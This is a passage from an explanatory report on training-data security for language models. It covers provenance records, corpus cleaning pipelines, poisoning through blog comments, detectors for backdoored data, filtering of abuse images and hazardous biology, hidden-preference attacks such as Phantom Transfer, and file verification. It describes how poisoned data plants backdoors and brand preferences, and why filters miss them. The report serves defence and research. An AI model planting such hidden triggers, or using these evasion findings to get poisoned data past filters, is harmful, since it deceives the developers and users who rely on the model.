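- hash and provenance
- statistical properties and sensitivity
- the software and other datasets it depends on
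- licence

The provenance field covers the data's sources, collection method, processing and labelling steps, creator and, for synthetic data, how it was generated. Models and whole systems also have a field for the date of their last update, but datasets don't. This is an odd gap, because what a web address points to can change over time.

The list is voluntary. The working group also warns that a bill of materials isn't enough by itself and has to feed into other security tools, such as vulnerability scanners. This is a bigger limitation for data than for software, because a customer can only look up a poisoned dataset after someone has discovered the poisoning.

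CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July jointly with many foreign agencies, covers all software. One of those agencies, ASD's ACSC (2026) in Australia, notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

### What the security agencies advise

The most detailed official advice on training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations to record the origin of data in a signed database that nobody can change unnoticed, and to hash datasets in storage and in transit. For datasets that list web addresses, they endorse published hashes and also recommend that compilers periodically download the data again to check for changes.

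The agencies have less to offer on web crawls, where no one approved an earlier version of each page to compare with the saved copy. They suggest trusting material only if it appears on many different websites. This would make an attack more expensive, but it would exclude a recipe published on only one blog and might admit propaganda articles copied across hundreds of sites.

The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check their data properly to avoid web-crawled datasets for now. Very few enterprises build a corpus from a web crawl. They use models that developers trained on one, and here the agencies recommend asking for a formal certification that the training data contained no *known* compromised data. A developer that has never looked for poisoned data could truthfully sign this. The agencies also suggest that developers should ideally provide test results for their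 filters, and these would give an enterprise much more information than the certification.

The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that this does little against backdoors.

### How many models and datasets have records

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face list their training datasets in their metadata, and 29.6% list the model they derive from. The count includes every upload, and many are probably experiments that nobody uses, since only 7.7% of the models had received even one "like".

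Disclosure is better for popular models, but it is getting worse. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used trained annotators to examine 2,875 of the most downloaded models on the platform. Up to 2022, models whose training data was both disclosed and available accounted for 79.3% of downloads in this sample. In the first eight months of 2025 they accounted for 39.8%, while the share for models that disclosed nothing about their data had risen from 9.8% to 43.1%. "Available" means only that people can get the data, which may come without hashes or any record of how it was handled.

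A bill of materials can be formally valid yet contain little useful information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used a tool from the security organisation OWASP to generate bills for 97,940 models from information their publishers had put online. Every bill had all the fields that the format requires, but descriptions, limitations and safety information were often thin or missing. Because the researchers generated the bills themselves, the study measures what publishers disclose, not how many issue bills.

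Dataset makers tend to describe what is in a dataset more fully than how it was collected. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), descriptions of the contents scored 0.92 out of 1 for completeness, while details of the collection process were generally scarce. The study attributes some of the high scores to repositories whose upload forms ask for the information, so hosting platforms could probably get fuller documentation by asking for more. *VIDS* (2026) also gives low provenance scores to four public collections of medical images, which average 8%, but it scores them against its own proposed standard, which their makers had never seen.

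### Three difficult cases

Suppose a data supplier publishes example conversations for training customer-service assistants and plants a backdoor in a few hundred of them. The dataset's provenance record gives the true source, date, licence and hash. An enterprise that checks every field will confirm only that it received what the supplier meant to send. The NSA and its partners make a related point about content credentials, which are signed labels that show a media file's origin and edits. They say the labels alone don't show whether the content is true. The provenance record becomes useful once someone finds the backdoor, because other customers can then check whether they trained on the same dataset. It may also deter a supplier with a reputation to lose, but probably not a new one without a reputation.

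The second case is a stranger's comment on the cooking blog. The record gives the blog's address, and a developer who trusts the blog will keep the page. The record is accurate, but it will mislead a developer who assumes that the page's owner wrote everything on it. Graf and colleagues showed that most comments survive text extraction, which also removes the layout that set them apart from the recipe. A developer could label each passage as article or comment before extraction and then filter the comments more strictly, but the label still wouldn't identify the commenter. Wikipedia keeps better records, since its edit history links each change to a time and an account, but anyone can open an account.

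Synthetic data, which another model wrote, is the hardest of the three to trace. A good record would name the model and its version, the prompts and the date. If someone later discovers that the model had a planted preference for one brand of flour, the record shows which training examples to suspect. It can't show where the preference came from, because that requires the model's own training corpus, which its developer has usually not published. Even the Olmo project, one of the most open, has this gap. Its team released its training data, including worked reasoning from Google's models, but anyone tracing those passages can get no further than the models.

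## Cleaning: how a corpus is filtered step by step

When the record of origin is missing or incomplete, a developer can still examine the text itself. Every large web corpus goes through several rounds of automatic cleaning. Whether this removes poisoned data depends on what the people who wrote the filters were trying to remove.

### The Dolma 3 pipeline

The Olmo 3 models were trained on Dolma 3, a dataset that Ettinger and colleagues built mostly from 104 crawls made by Common Crawl between 2013 and 2024. They extracted the text themselves. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) did the same for a similar corpus in *The FineWeb Datasets*, after finding that Common Crawl's ready-made text kept too many navigation menus and that models trained on it performed worse.

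Seven sets of rules then removed about 85% of the documents.

| Step | What it targets | Share of all documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklists | Spam and adult sites | 0.9% |
| Length limits | Very short and very long documents | 40.4% |
| Symbol rules | Pages with too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Repetition rules | Pages that repeat the same lines or phrases | 12.5% |
| Line rules | Lines full of numbers, and phrases such as "items in cart" | 2.8% |
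| Language filter | Pages not in English | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Pages with under five sentences, or many odd ones | 3.7% |

A blocklist is a list of unwanted sites. *FLUX* (2026) documents another pipeline, in which a program looks up each page's domain in the list and then searches the full address for banned words, without reading the page itself. These address filters removed about 0.3% of the tokens. A blocklist can only stop sites that somebody has already reported, and it doesn't catch a bad comment on a respectable site.

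The recipe from the cooking blog would pass the address check but might fail later. An ingredient list has many numbers and few full sentences, so the line rules could delete most of it and the sentence rules could then discard the page. The page would be more likely to be kept if the recipe had an introduction written in full sentences.

These rules are very cheap. The whole stage cost about $11,300, or 4.5 cents per million documents.

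The Olmo team then deduplicated the documents, first removing exact copies by hash. This left near-copies, such as the same article under two different page headers. To find them, the team broke each document into overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity *J* of two documents is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs that occur in either. Calculating *J* for every pair among billions of documents is infeasible, so the team used MinHash, which computes a set of short codes for each document. Any one code matches between two documents with probability *J*. The team arranged the codes in 26 groups of 11 and treated two documents as possible duplicates if all 11 codes in at least one group matched. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − *J*¹¹)²⁶, which is about 90% for *J* = 0.8 and about 1% for *J* = 0.5. The team then compared the possible duplicates directly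 to remove false matches.

From each cluster of near-copies, the team kept the version that Common Crawl had saved most recently. This makes sense if the latest version is the most accurate, but it can also select a copy whose only change is a newly added malicious comment. Finally, the team removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 words), which made up 14% of the remaining text.

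Finally, two classifiers, small models that sort text into categories, labelled each page with one of 24 topics and a quality score. The team had trained the quality classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from examples of good text, including answers to instructions, plain-language explanations from Reddit and conversations with chatbots. Its score measures how much a page resembles those examples. Within each topic, the team dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A poisoned page written like a helpful explanation could therefore appear in the corpus several times.

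### Why the filters don't target attackers

Each rule addresses a practical problem. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) attributes repeated text to crawling errors and poor sources, and says its rules on length and symbols are there because of machine-made spam, mostly lists of keywords. Spammers usually want to deceive search engines rather than models. Developers remove duplicates because a model learns little from reading the same page a hundred times and may memorise it.

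The way developers choose their filters also explains the gap. Penedo and colleagues tested more than fifty candidate filters by training small models that differed only in their data and comparing their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They kept a few that raised the scores. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the dataset behind Olmo, also evaluates its filters by the test scores of a small model. This method works well for finding filters that make models more capable, but it can't find one that removes backdoors, because a backdoored model may score as well on ordinary tests as a clean one, as the agent experiments showed.

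The filters also don't check whether a page is true. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran deliberately wrong text and code through four public pipelines and concluded that the pipelines filter documents by form, not correctness. Learned quality classifiers had the same weakness as hand-written rules.

### How often a public comment reaches the corpus

Even filters with other purposes will remove some poisoned text by accident. Graf and colleagues estimated how much, for text that strangers post in public comments. They split the journey from web page to corpus into three steps and multiplied the probabilities:

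P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that a crawled page has a comment system. P(captured) is the chance that a comment on such a page appears in the extracted text, and P(not filtered) is the chance that the extracted document then survives cleaning. The researchers ran the pages with their test comments, which averaged 37.5 words, through Dolma 3's published tools. The result was

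0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The last factor is the product of three pass rates. The general rules let through 28.8% of the pages, the language step (which includes a check for common English words) let through 40.4% of those, and the quality filter let through 47.1% of the rest. Most of the protection came from rules about the form and language of the whole page. Pages survived 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with the planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. They also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival. That makes sense if a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it.

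Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. This comparison is rough, since the first figure is a share of the pages that enter the pipeline and the second is a share of the documents that come out. It also assumes that an attacker can post on every page with a comment system. In their separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%, below Wikipedia's share. Some of the remaining sites probably also have protection against automated posting that a saved page doesn't show. The researchers posted nothing on real sites, so nobody knows how many attempts would fail.

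At 0.13%, an attacker who chose crawled pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 documents into the corpus. That number was enough in the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, but their documents were much longer than a comment, so 250 comments might well achieve less.

Automated advertisements are not a workable route into Common Crawl, although anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once. The page that a site sends out contains only an empty box and a small program for each advertisement, which arrives when a visitor's browser runs the program. Common Crawl saves the page without running the program. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in its archive. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared, but usually inside a frame that the browser treats as a separate document.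 About 6% of the slots put text on the page itself, all of which turned out to be automatic topic links or stray code. These results cover only automated advertising. A sponsored article is part of the page, so a crawler will save it like any other article.

### What the comments did to a model

Getting text into the corpus helps an attacker only if it changes the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company, such as a car maker, over a rival. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the attacker's chosen company.

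When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the preference in the 1.3-billion-parameter model rose 19.0 percentage points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. Clean post-training reduced the effect to 2.6 points. The effect was initially similar in the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, but 7.4 points remained after post-training.

The 0.1% in this experiment is a share of tokens, while the 0.13% in the inclusion estimate is a share of documents, so the experiment used a much larger dose. A comment of 37.5 words makes up only about 3% of an average document in the Olmo 3 mix. If 0.13% of the documents contained one, the comments would make up roughly 0.004% of the tokens. The researchers also tested a dose of 0.001% of tokens, where the effect on the largest model was 11.2 points before post-training and 2.3 points after it. Almost the same effect remained after post-training at the 0.1% dose.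 With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a remaining effect of two or three points may be mostly noise. Post-training seems to have done more against this attack than the filters did, at least for a mild preference without a trigger.

### Lowering one factor at a time

The estimate is a product, so halving any factor halves the result. Graf and colleagues propose several defences, each of which acts on a particular factor.

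Site owners can lower P(injectable) by requiring people to log in before they comment. Anyone can open an account, but opening thousands takes effort, and a site can limit how often each account posts. WordPress, a common program for running websites, was used on 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could reach a large part of the web.

Developers can lower P(captured) by treating comments separately during extraction. Stripping out all comments reduces this factor, and therefore the product, to nearly zero, whatever site owners do. But it also removes good text. The most useful sentence on a cooking blog may be a comment that says to halve the salt, and the answers on a help forum are all replies from strangers. Developers could instead keep the comments and filter them more strictly, which lowers P(not filtered).

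Comparing successive crawls also lowers P(not filtered). If a page has gained new comments since the last crawl, a developer can mark it as riskier and hold it back. This would mark every active discussion on the web, and it can't help with pages crawled only once. Developers would also need to change deduplication, because a pipeline like Dolma 3's throws away the older version.

If three measures each halved a different factor, the estimate would fall from 0.13% to about 0.017%, and the attacker would need about 1.5 million attempts instead of 190,000. None of these measures requires anyone to recognise a malicious comment.

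### Why rare poison is hard to filter

Recognising malicious text is much harder, mainly because there is so little of it. Consider a hypothetical corpus of one billion documents, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter catches 90% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand (a false positive rate of 0.1%). Most developers would be very pleased with such a filter.

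The filter removes 900 malicious documents and about a million harmless ones, and leaves 100 malicious documents in the corpus. Only about one in 1,100 of the documents it flags (0.09%) is malicious.

The filter is quite good for cleaning. The developer loses only 0.1% of the corpus, far less than the length rules alone remove, and the 100 poisoned documents it misses are too few to have worked in the gibberish experiment, though they may be enough for some other attack. The filter is of little use as an alarm, because it would flag a million documents even if nobody had attacked the corpus, so a flag is hardly any evidence of an attack. Checking the flagged documents at one a minute would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

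The developer can make the filter stricter. Suppose it then catches 99% of the malicious documents but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Only 10 malicious documents remain, but the filter also discards 50 million harmless ones. Compared with the looser filter, it removes 90 more malicious documents and 49 million more harmless ones.

The developer could also run a second filter over the documents the first one flagged. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, it would flag 810 malicious documents and about 1,000 harmless ones, few enough for people to read. But requiring both filters to agree would leave 190 malicious documents in the corpus instead of 100. In practice, two filters will often make the same mistakes.

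Filters do not remove harmless documents at random. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that widely used rules removed a lot of high-quality technical text at their usual settings, so the developers sorted pages by subject before filtering them. Penedo and colleagues found that a rule against lines without closing punctuation removed about 30% of tokens on its own. When they removed near-copies across all their crawls at once, up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls disappeared. In a crawl from 2013, the 10% that remained was worse than the 90% they had removed. A filter for poisoned text that wrongly flagged 0.1% of pages could do real damage if those pages included most of the web's material on an obscure programming language.

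### Detectors for poisoned text

Researchers have designed other methods specifically for poisoned data. Most are meant for fine-tuning datasets, which may have only thousands of examples, and cost is a serious obstacle to using these methods on a whole corpus.

One approach relies on unusual words. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains a method called ONION, which uses a small language model to measure the perplexity of a text, deletes one word, and measures it again. The score of a word is

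perplexity of the full text − perplexity of the text without that word.

If a recipe says "simmer the carburettor beans for an hour", deleting "carburettor" makes the sentence much easier to predict, so the word gets a high score. The method runs the model once on the full text and once more for each word, so a document of 1,000 words takes 1,001 runs, and 9.7 billion such documents would take almost ten trillion. Measuring the perplexity of each document once takes far less compute, but a single odd word has little effect on the average. Neither version works against a trigger that is an ordinary phrase in an ordinary place. Fluent false text can also look more normal than accurate text. The deliberately wrong text in *Anti-AI in the Wild* had a lower median perplexity than real web pages.

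Another approach is to group examples by the numbers a model computes when it processes them. These numbers, called internal representations, tend to be similar for similar texts. Poisoned examples often share a feature, such as a trigger, so they may form their own group. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) instead groups examples by their gradients, which describe how training on each example would change the model's parameters. It compresses each gradient to 32 numbers before grouping, then discards the smaller group on the assumption that an attacker poisons only a small part of the data.

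That assumption is reasonable for the supermarket's customer conversations, but a web corpus has countless small groups, such as knitting patterns or chess notation, and nearly all of them are harmless. Grouping also requires comparing examples with each other. Ten thousand examples form about 50 million pairs, and 9.7 billion documents form about 47 billion billion. Sampling doesn't help much, because a random million documents from the Olmo 3 mix would probably include none of 250 poisoned ones. *GradSentry* (2026) notes that such methods need enough data, especially when the poisoned group is much smaller than the clean one. It proposes scoring each example separately by how widely its gradient spreads over different directions. This avoids the comparisons but still requires running a model on every document.

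A developer can also use a language model to review the data. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the model read 1,000 examples, listed any suspicious themes, and removed every example in the dataset that matched one. This defence and ten others failed to stop the study's own poison. In a web corpus, the first 1,000 documents would almost certainly contain no poison, so the model would have to judge every document without a list of suspicious themes. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, reading the Olmo 3 mix would cost about $590,000, more than 50 times the cost of all the rules that cleaned it. Models also judge subtle errors unreliably. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six models to find the faults in deliberately wrong text and code, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between models and human reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while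 the humans reached 0.92 among themselves.

Rewriting documents can remove poison without first finding it. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that translates each text into another language and back to try to remove the trigger. Graf and colleagues tested paraphrasing by a language model on four kinds of poison. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and text that repeated an earlier instruction in 1.0%. For poison that pairs a trigger with a harmful answer, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents and the answer in 70%. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it removes poison that depends on exact wording but leaves poison that is a plain statement. Paraphrasing also takes more compute than review, because the model has to write the whole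 corpus as well as read it, and it may add mistakes to pages that had none.

Developers can cut these costs by using the expensive methods only on the riskiest pages. Pages with comments make up 3.4% of the crawl. If they make up the same share of the mix, having a language model review only those pages would cost about $20,000 instead of $590,000. This only works if developers record which pages have comments before they extract the text.

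## What filtering has removed and what it has missed

Filters work best on content that somebody has already identified. Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case, because child-protection bodies keep lists of hashes of known images. Nobody has a complete list of texts about dangerous biology, but their vocabulary makes them fairly easy to find. Some text is much harder to catch because it looks harmless to every reader but still changes a model trained on it.

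### Known illegal images

LAION-5B is a dataset of 5.8 billion image addresses with captions, which the nonprofit LAION compiled from Common Crawl's archive. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. LAION filtered the dataset for child abuse material before releasing it. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that the dataset still contained links to many hundreds of known abuse images.

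Thiel focused on links that LAION's own classifier had marked unsafe, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, computed a perceptual hash of each picture and compared it with lists of known abuse images. Thiel also used exact hashes, classifiers and a search for pictures that resembled one another. The researchers never looked at the images themselves. They reported matches to the authorities, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

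The study found 3,226 suspected CSAM images, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. It examined just over 32 million entries, about 0.6% of the dataset, and the researchers called their count "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

LAION withdrew the dataset at once and reissued it eight months later. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from journalists, one day before publication. It couldn't recall the copies that other people had downloaded, so it urged those people to delete or clean them.

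To clean the dataset, LAION obtained 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, and a further set from Thiel. LAION had already hashed each of its own images in early 2023 to defend against poisoning, because of research by Carlini and colleagues on expired domains. Staff could therefore compare the two sets of hashes without opening any images. They removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million.

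LAION then removed about 65 million more entries that its classifier scored as very likely unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious keywords. That is around 29,000 entries for every match. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete the entries that were removed. Because the illegal links are hidden among millions of other removed entries, the comparison doesn't give criminals a usable list of them.

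LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound on the links to abuse material and believes that more than half of them no longer worked. The bound only covers images that LAION's partners knew about by July 2024. Thiel's methods had turned up many new candidates, which outside bodies then verified, so the existing lists were clearly incomplete. LAION's check also relied on exact hashes, so a resized copy of a known image at a new address would have passed.

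Hash lists cover only images that someone has already found. Before the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) adds a hash to its list, analysts review the image at least three times, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Image generators worsen the problem because they can produce new abuse images faster than reviewers can add their hashes. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

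### Later finds, and a million false alarms

The next discovery was in NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images from social media, pornography sites and elsewhere that researchers use to train nudity detectors for content moderation. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of the images were known or suspected to show abuse or other harmful material involving minors. That is about one in a thousand, a far higher rate than in LAION-5B. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The centre searched only for material it already knew, so this count may be too low as well.

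Amazon set its filter to miss as little as possible, and during 2025 it reported more than a million suspected child abuse images and videos from its training data to NCMEC. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" and expected many false positives. Amazon removed all the flagged material before training.

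People then reviewed the 1,098,047 flagged items. Amazon confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and judged the other 99.6% to be false positives. Even so, the filter must have flagged only a small share of the harmless items it scanned. Amazon says it scanned billions of items, and if that means at least two billion, the filter wrongly flagged at most about one harmless item in 1,800.

The false alarms hardly mattered for cleaning, since Amazon could spare a million harmless files, but they mattered a great deal to the people receiving the reports. NCMEC told Bloomberg, whose article The Star republished, that it could do nothing with the reports because they gave almost no information about where the files came from. The reports also misled the public. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how Amazon had ticked a box labelled "Generative AI", and how for months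 newspapers and politicians took its first 380,000 reports as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images. None of the reports concerned AI-generated images. Amazon later retracted the false positives and gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed files so that it could act on them.

Google and OpenAI told reporters that they had also reported suspected abuse material from their training data, while Anthropic said it had searched and reported none. Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC received more than 12,000 reports in 2025 about abuse material that companies said was in training data, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

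Deleting illegal images doesn't necessarily stop a model from producing similar ones. Some people have proposed removing every picture of a child from the training data of image generators. CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a study presented in 2026, found that this offers limited protection and that people can get around it.

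### Hazardous knowledge

A developer may want a language model that knows plenty of biology but can't help anyone make a biological weapon. A hash list can't identify the documents to remove, because the same fact can be worded in many ways, so the filter has to recognise the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without it. A language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on sensitive topics. Any document with at least two of the terms counted as suspicious. More than 90% of documents had fewer and stayed in the corpus without further checks. The stricter version of the filter deleted every suspicious document, which removed 8.4% of the main pretraining data and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training.

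A milder version of the filter used a small classifier to recheck the documents that the keyword list had flagged in the final set. The classifier cleared nearly half of them, so the keyword list alone had evidently discarded a lot of ordinary science. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model, so any organisation that can pretrain a model has enough computing power for this kind of filtering.

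The researchers measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. The original questions were too easy to guess. Choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for choosing randomly among the four options. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no noticeable decline in general knowledge, reading or common-sense reasoning, although O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

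The filtering also withstood later training unusually well. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, across 10,000 parameter updates. The filtered models still resisted relearning it, while earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred updates. Even harmless fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled one of the best of these later safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. An enterprise that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own purposes could therefore remove a safeguard without meaning to.

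Still, 10,000 updates took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and an attacker who can afford that much computing can probably afford more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing time. The test questions and papers they used had cost another team more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information with the question. They wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about biology they had never learned. An assistant with a search tool could find and use such information in the same way. A safeguard added after pretraining, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped. However, no combination of defences withstood an attack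 that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed the high scorers and pretrained a model from scratch. Its accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of what the unfiltered model knew beyond chance:

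(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

At that setting, tests of science, coding, mathematics and general knowledge showed no significant loss. But two thirds of the measured knowledge remained, and the researchers left for future work whether the reduction would withstand later fine-tuning. The size of the effect isn't directly comparable with the *Deep Ignorance* result because the models, data and filters all differed.

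A filter that does well on synthetic examples may not work on real data. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless examples and tested six kinds of classifier on those. A large model with written instructions about what to flag did best. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model knew slightly more about the hazardous subjects than a model trained without any filtering. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic examples. A detector of poisoned text could have the same weakness if it has been tested only on examples made by its own designers.

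Commercial developers disclose little about what they filter. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said that year that it had removed hazardous biological material from the pretraining data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that the large companies could certainly filter their data this way but were too secretive for outsiders to know whether they did. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mentioned such filtering, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

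The well-documented success of filtering in biology may not carry over to behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other experiments from 2025 in which researchers filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because knowledge of a virus comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text. If they are right, a planted preference for one brand of flour is probably more like rudeness or compliance than like knowledge of a virus.

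### Data that looks harmless

Training data can pass on a trait without containing any suspicious vocabulary. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model with a particular trait generates text about something unrelated, and a second model picks up the trait by training on that text. For example, a model showed a stronger preference for owls after training on strings of random numbers generated by a model with that preference.

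The effect seemed to require two closely related models. When one company's model trained on text from another company's model, the trait almost disappeared. A developer could therefore hope to avoid the problem by knowing which model had written its training data.

*Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov and colleagues, removed much of that reassurance. The researchers built fine-tuning datasets of short answers to everyday requests, which were meant to make a model more concise. The answers also carried a hidden preference for one of four arbitrary subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Models from different companies learned the preference along with the concise style. To measure the preference, the researchers asked each model about 50 variations of a question such as which religion or country was its favourite, and counted how often it named the chosen subject. Models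 trained on clean data almost never did.

*Phantom Transfer* tests eleven defences that work on the data, including a control that deletes a random tenth of the examples. In some of the others, the researchers gave the defender far more help than a real one would have. They told a language model exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, and asked it to remove suspicious examples. They also had a model paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the promoted subject after training on the remaining data.

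| Subject | Random tenth removed | Filtered by a fully informed model | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Rewriting clearly helped in some cases, and on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini it cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%. But it left most of the preferences well above the clean baseline, and on the smaller model the rate for the United Kingdom rose. Filtering did little because neither the language models nor a check for unusual word frequencies caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same as the share of clean examples they wrongly flagged. The same two methods had caught every example of an ordinary backdoor that relied on an odd phrase.

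For the most generous defence, the researchers trained a classifier on real poisoned examples for all four subjects, which a defender wouldn't have in practice. The classifier sorted examples into five classes with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The defence stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini completely but failed against the other three.

The researchers don't know exactly why the attack works. They suspect that models learn during pretraining to associate subtle patterns of wording with particular subjects, and that thousands of answers can then push a model in one direction even if no single answer reveals anything. That would explain why open-ended requests, which allow more choice of wording, carried the preference better than requests with only one sensible answer. They didn't formally test whether human reviewers could notice a pattern that the software had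 missed.

All the experiments on this attack used fine-tuning, and in most of them every example was poisoned. Success depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, so someone who adds a few pages to a web crawl would probably achieve nothing this way. A data supplier who provides a whole fine-tuning dataset is a more realistic attacker. Results also varied unpredictably. With Reagan as the subject, the attack reached 96% on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B but 6% on Google's Gemma 4 12B, and GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective dataset in favour of Stalin. The experiments covered only short answers and mostly simple preferences, so they don't show that someone could hide a more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code, in the same way.

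Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with audits of the whole dataset and of the finished model. None of these is sufficient alone. In their tests, asking a model direct questions often exposed a simple preference but worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger.

A developer can secure a model by inspecting its training data only if the harm is visible in the data. It is visible in an abuse image, which is illegal whether or not a model trains on it, and in a paper on dangerous viruses, which contains the same facts for every reader. It isn't visible in a short, correct answer to a trivia question, which may do harm only when combined with thousands of others. So a developer's assurance that it filtered its data means little unless the developer also says what the filter was looking for.

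Suppose the supermarket chain buys 10,000 sample answers that a data supplier generated with another company's model. Its staff could read them all, find every one accurate and polite, and still not know whether training on them would make the assistant favour one brand of flour. They would learn more by comparing the assistant's recommendations before and after training.

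## Verification: checking that data and models are what their suppliers say

Most of what the supermarket chain knows about a dataset it buys or a model it downloads comes from the supplier. Verification is a check that someone other than the supplier can carry out and that a dishonest supplier would probably fail. A developer's statement about its training data, however detailed, is not verification.

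People often run together four claims that need different checks:

- Nobody has changed this file.
- This party issued it.
- The developer trained this model on this data.
- The developer trained it on nothing else.

Checking a file's integrity and its issuer takes little computation and works for models of any size. Checking which data a model was trained on is much harder, and researchers have mostly demonstrated it on small models.

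### Hashes and hash trees

A hash comparison shows whether one file has changed. A model usually comes as many files, so *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a manifest, a list with a hash for every file. Very large files can have a hash for each portion, so that several processors can work at once. A single root hash then represents the whole list.

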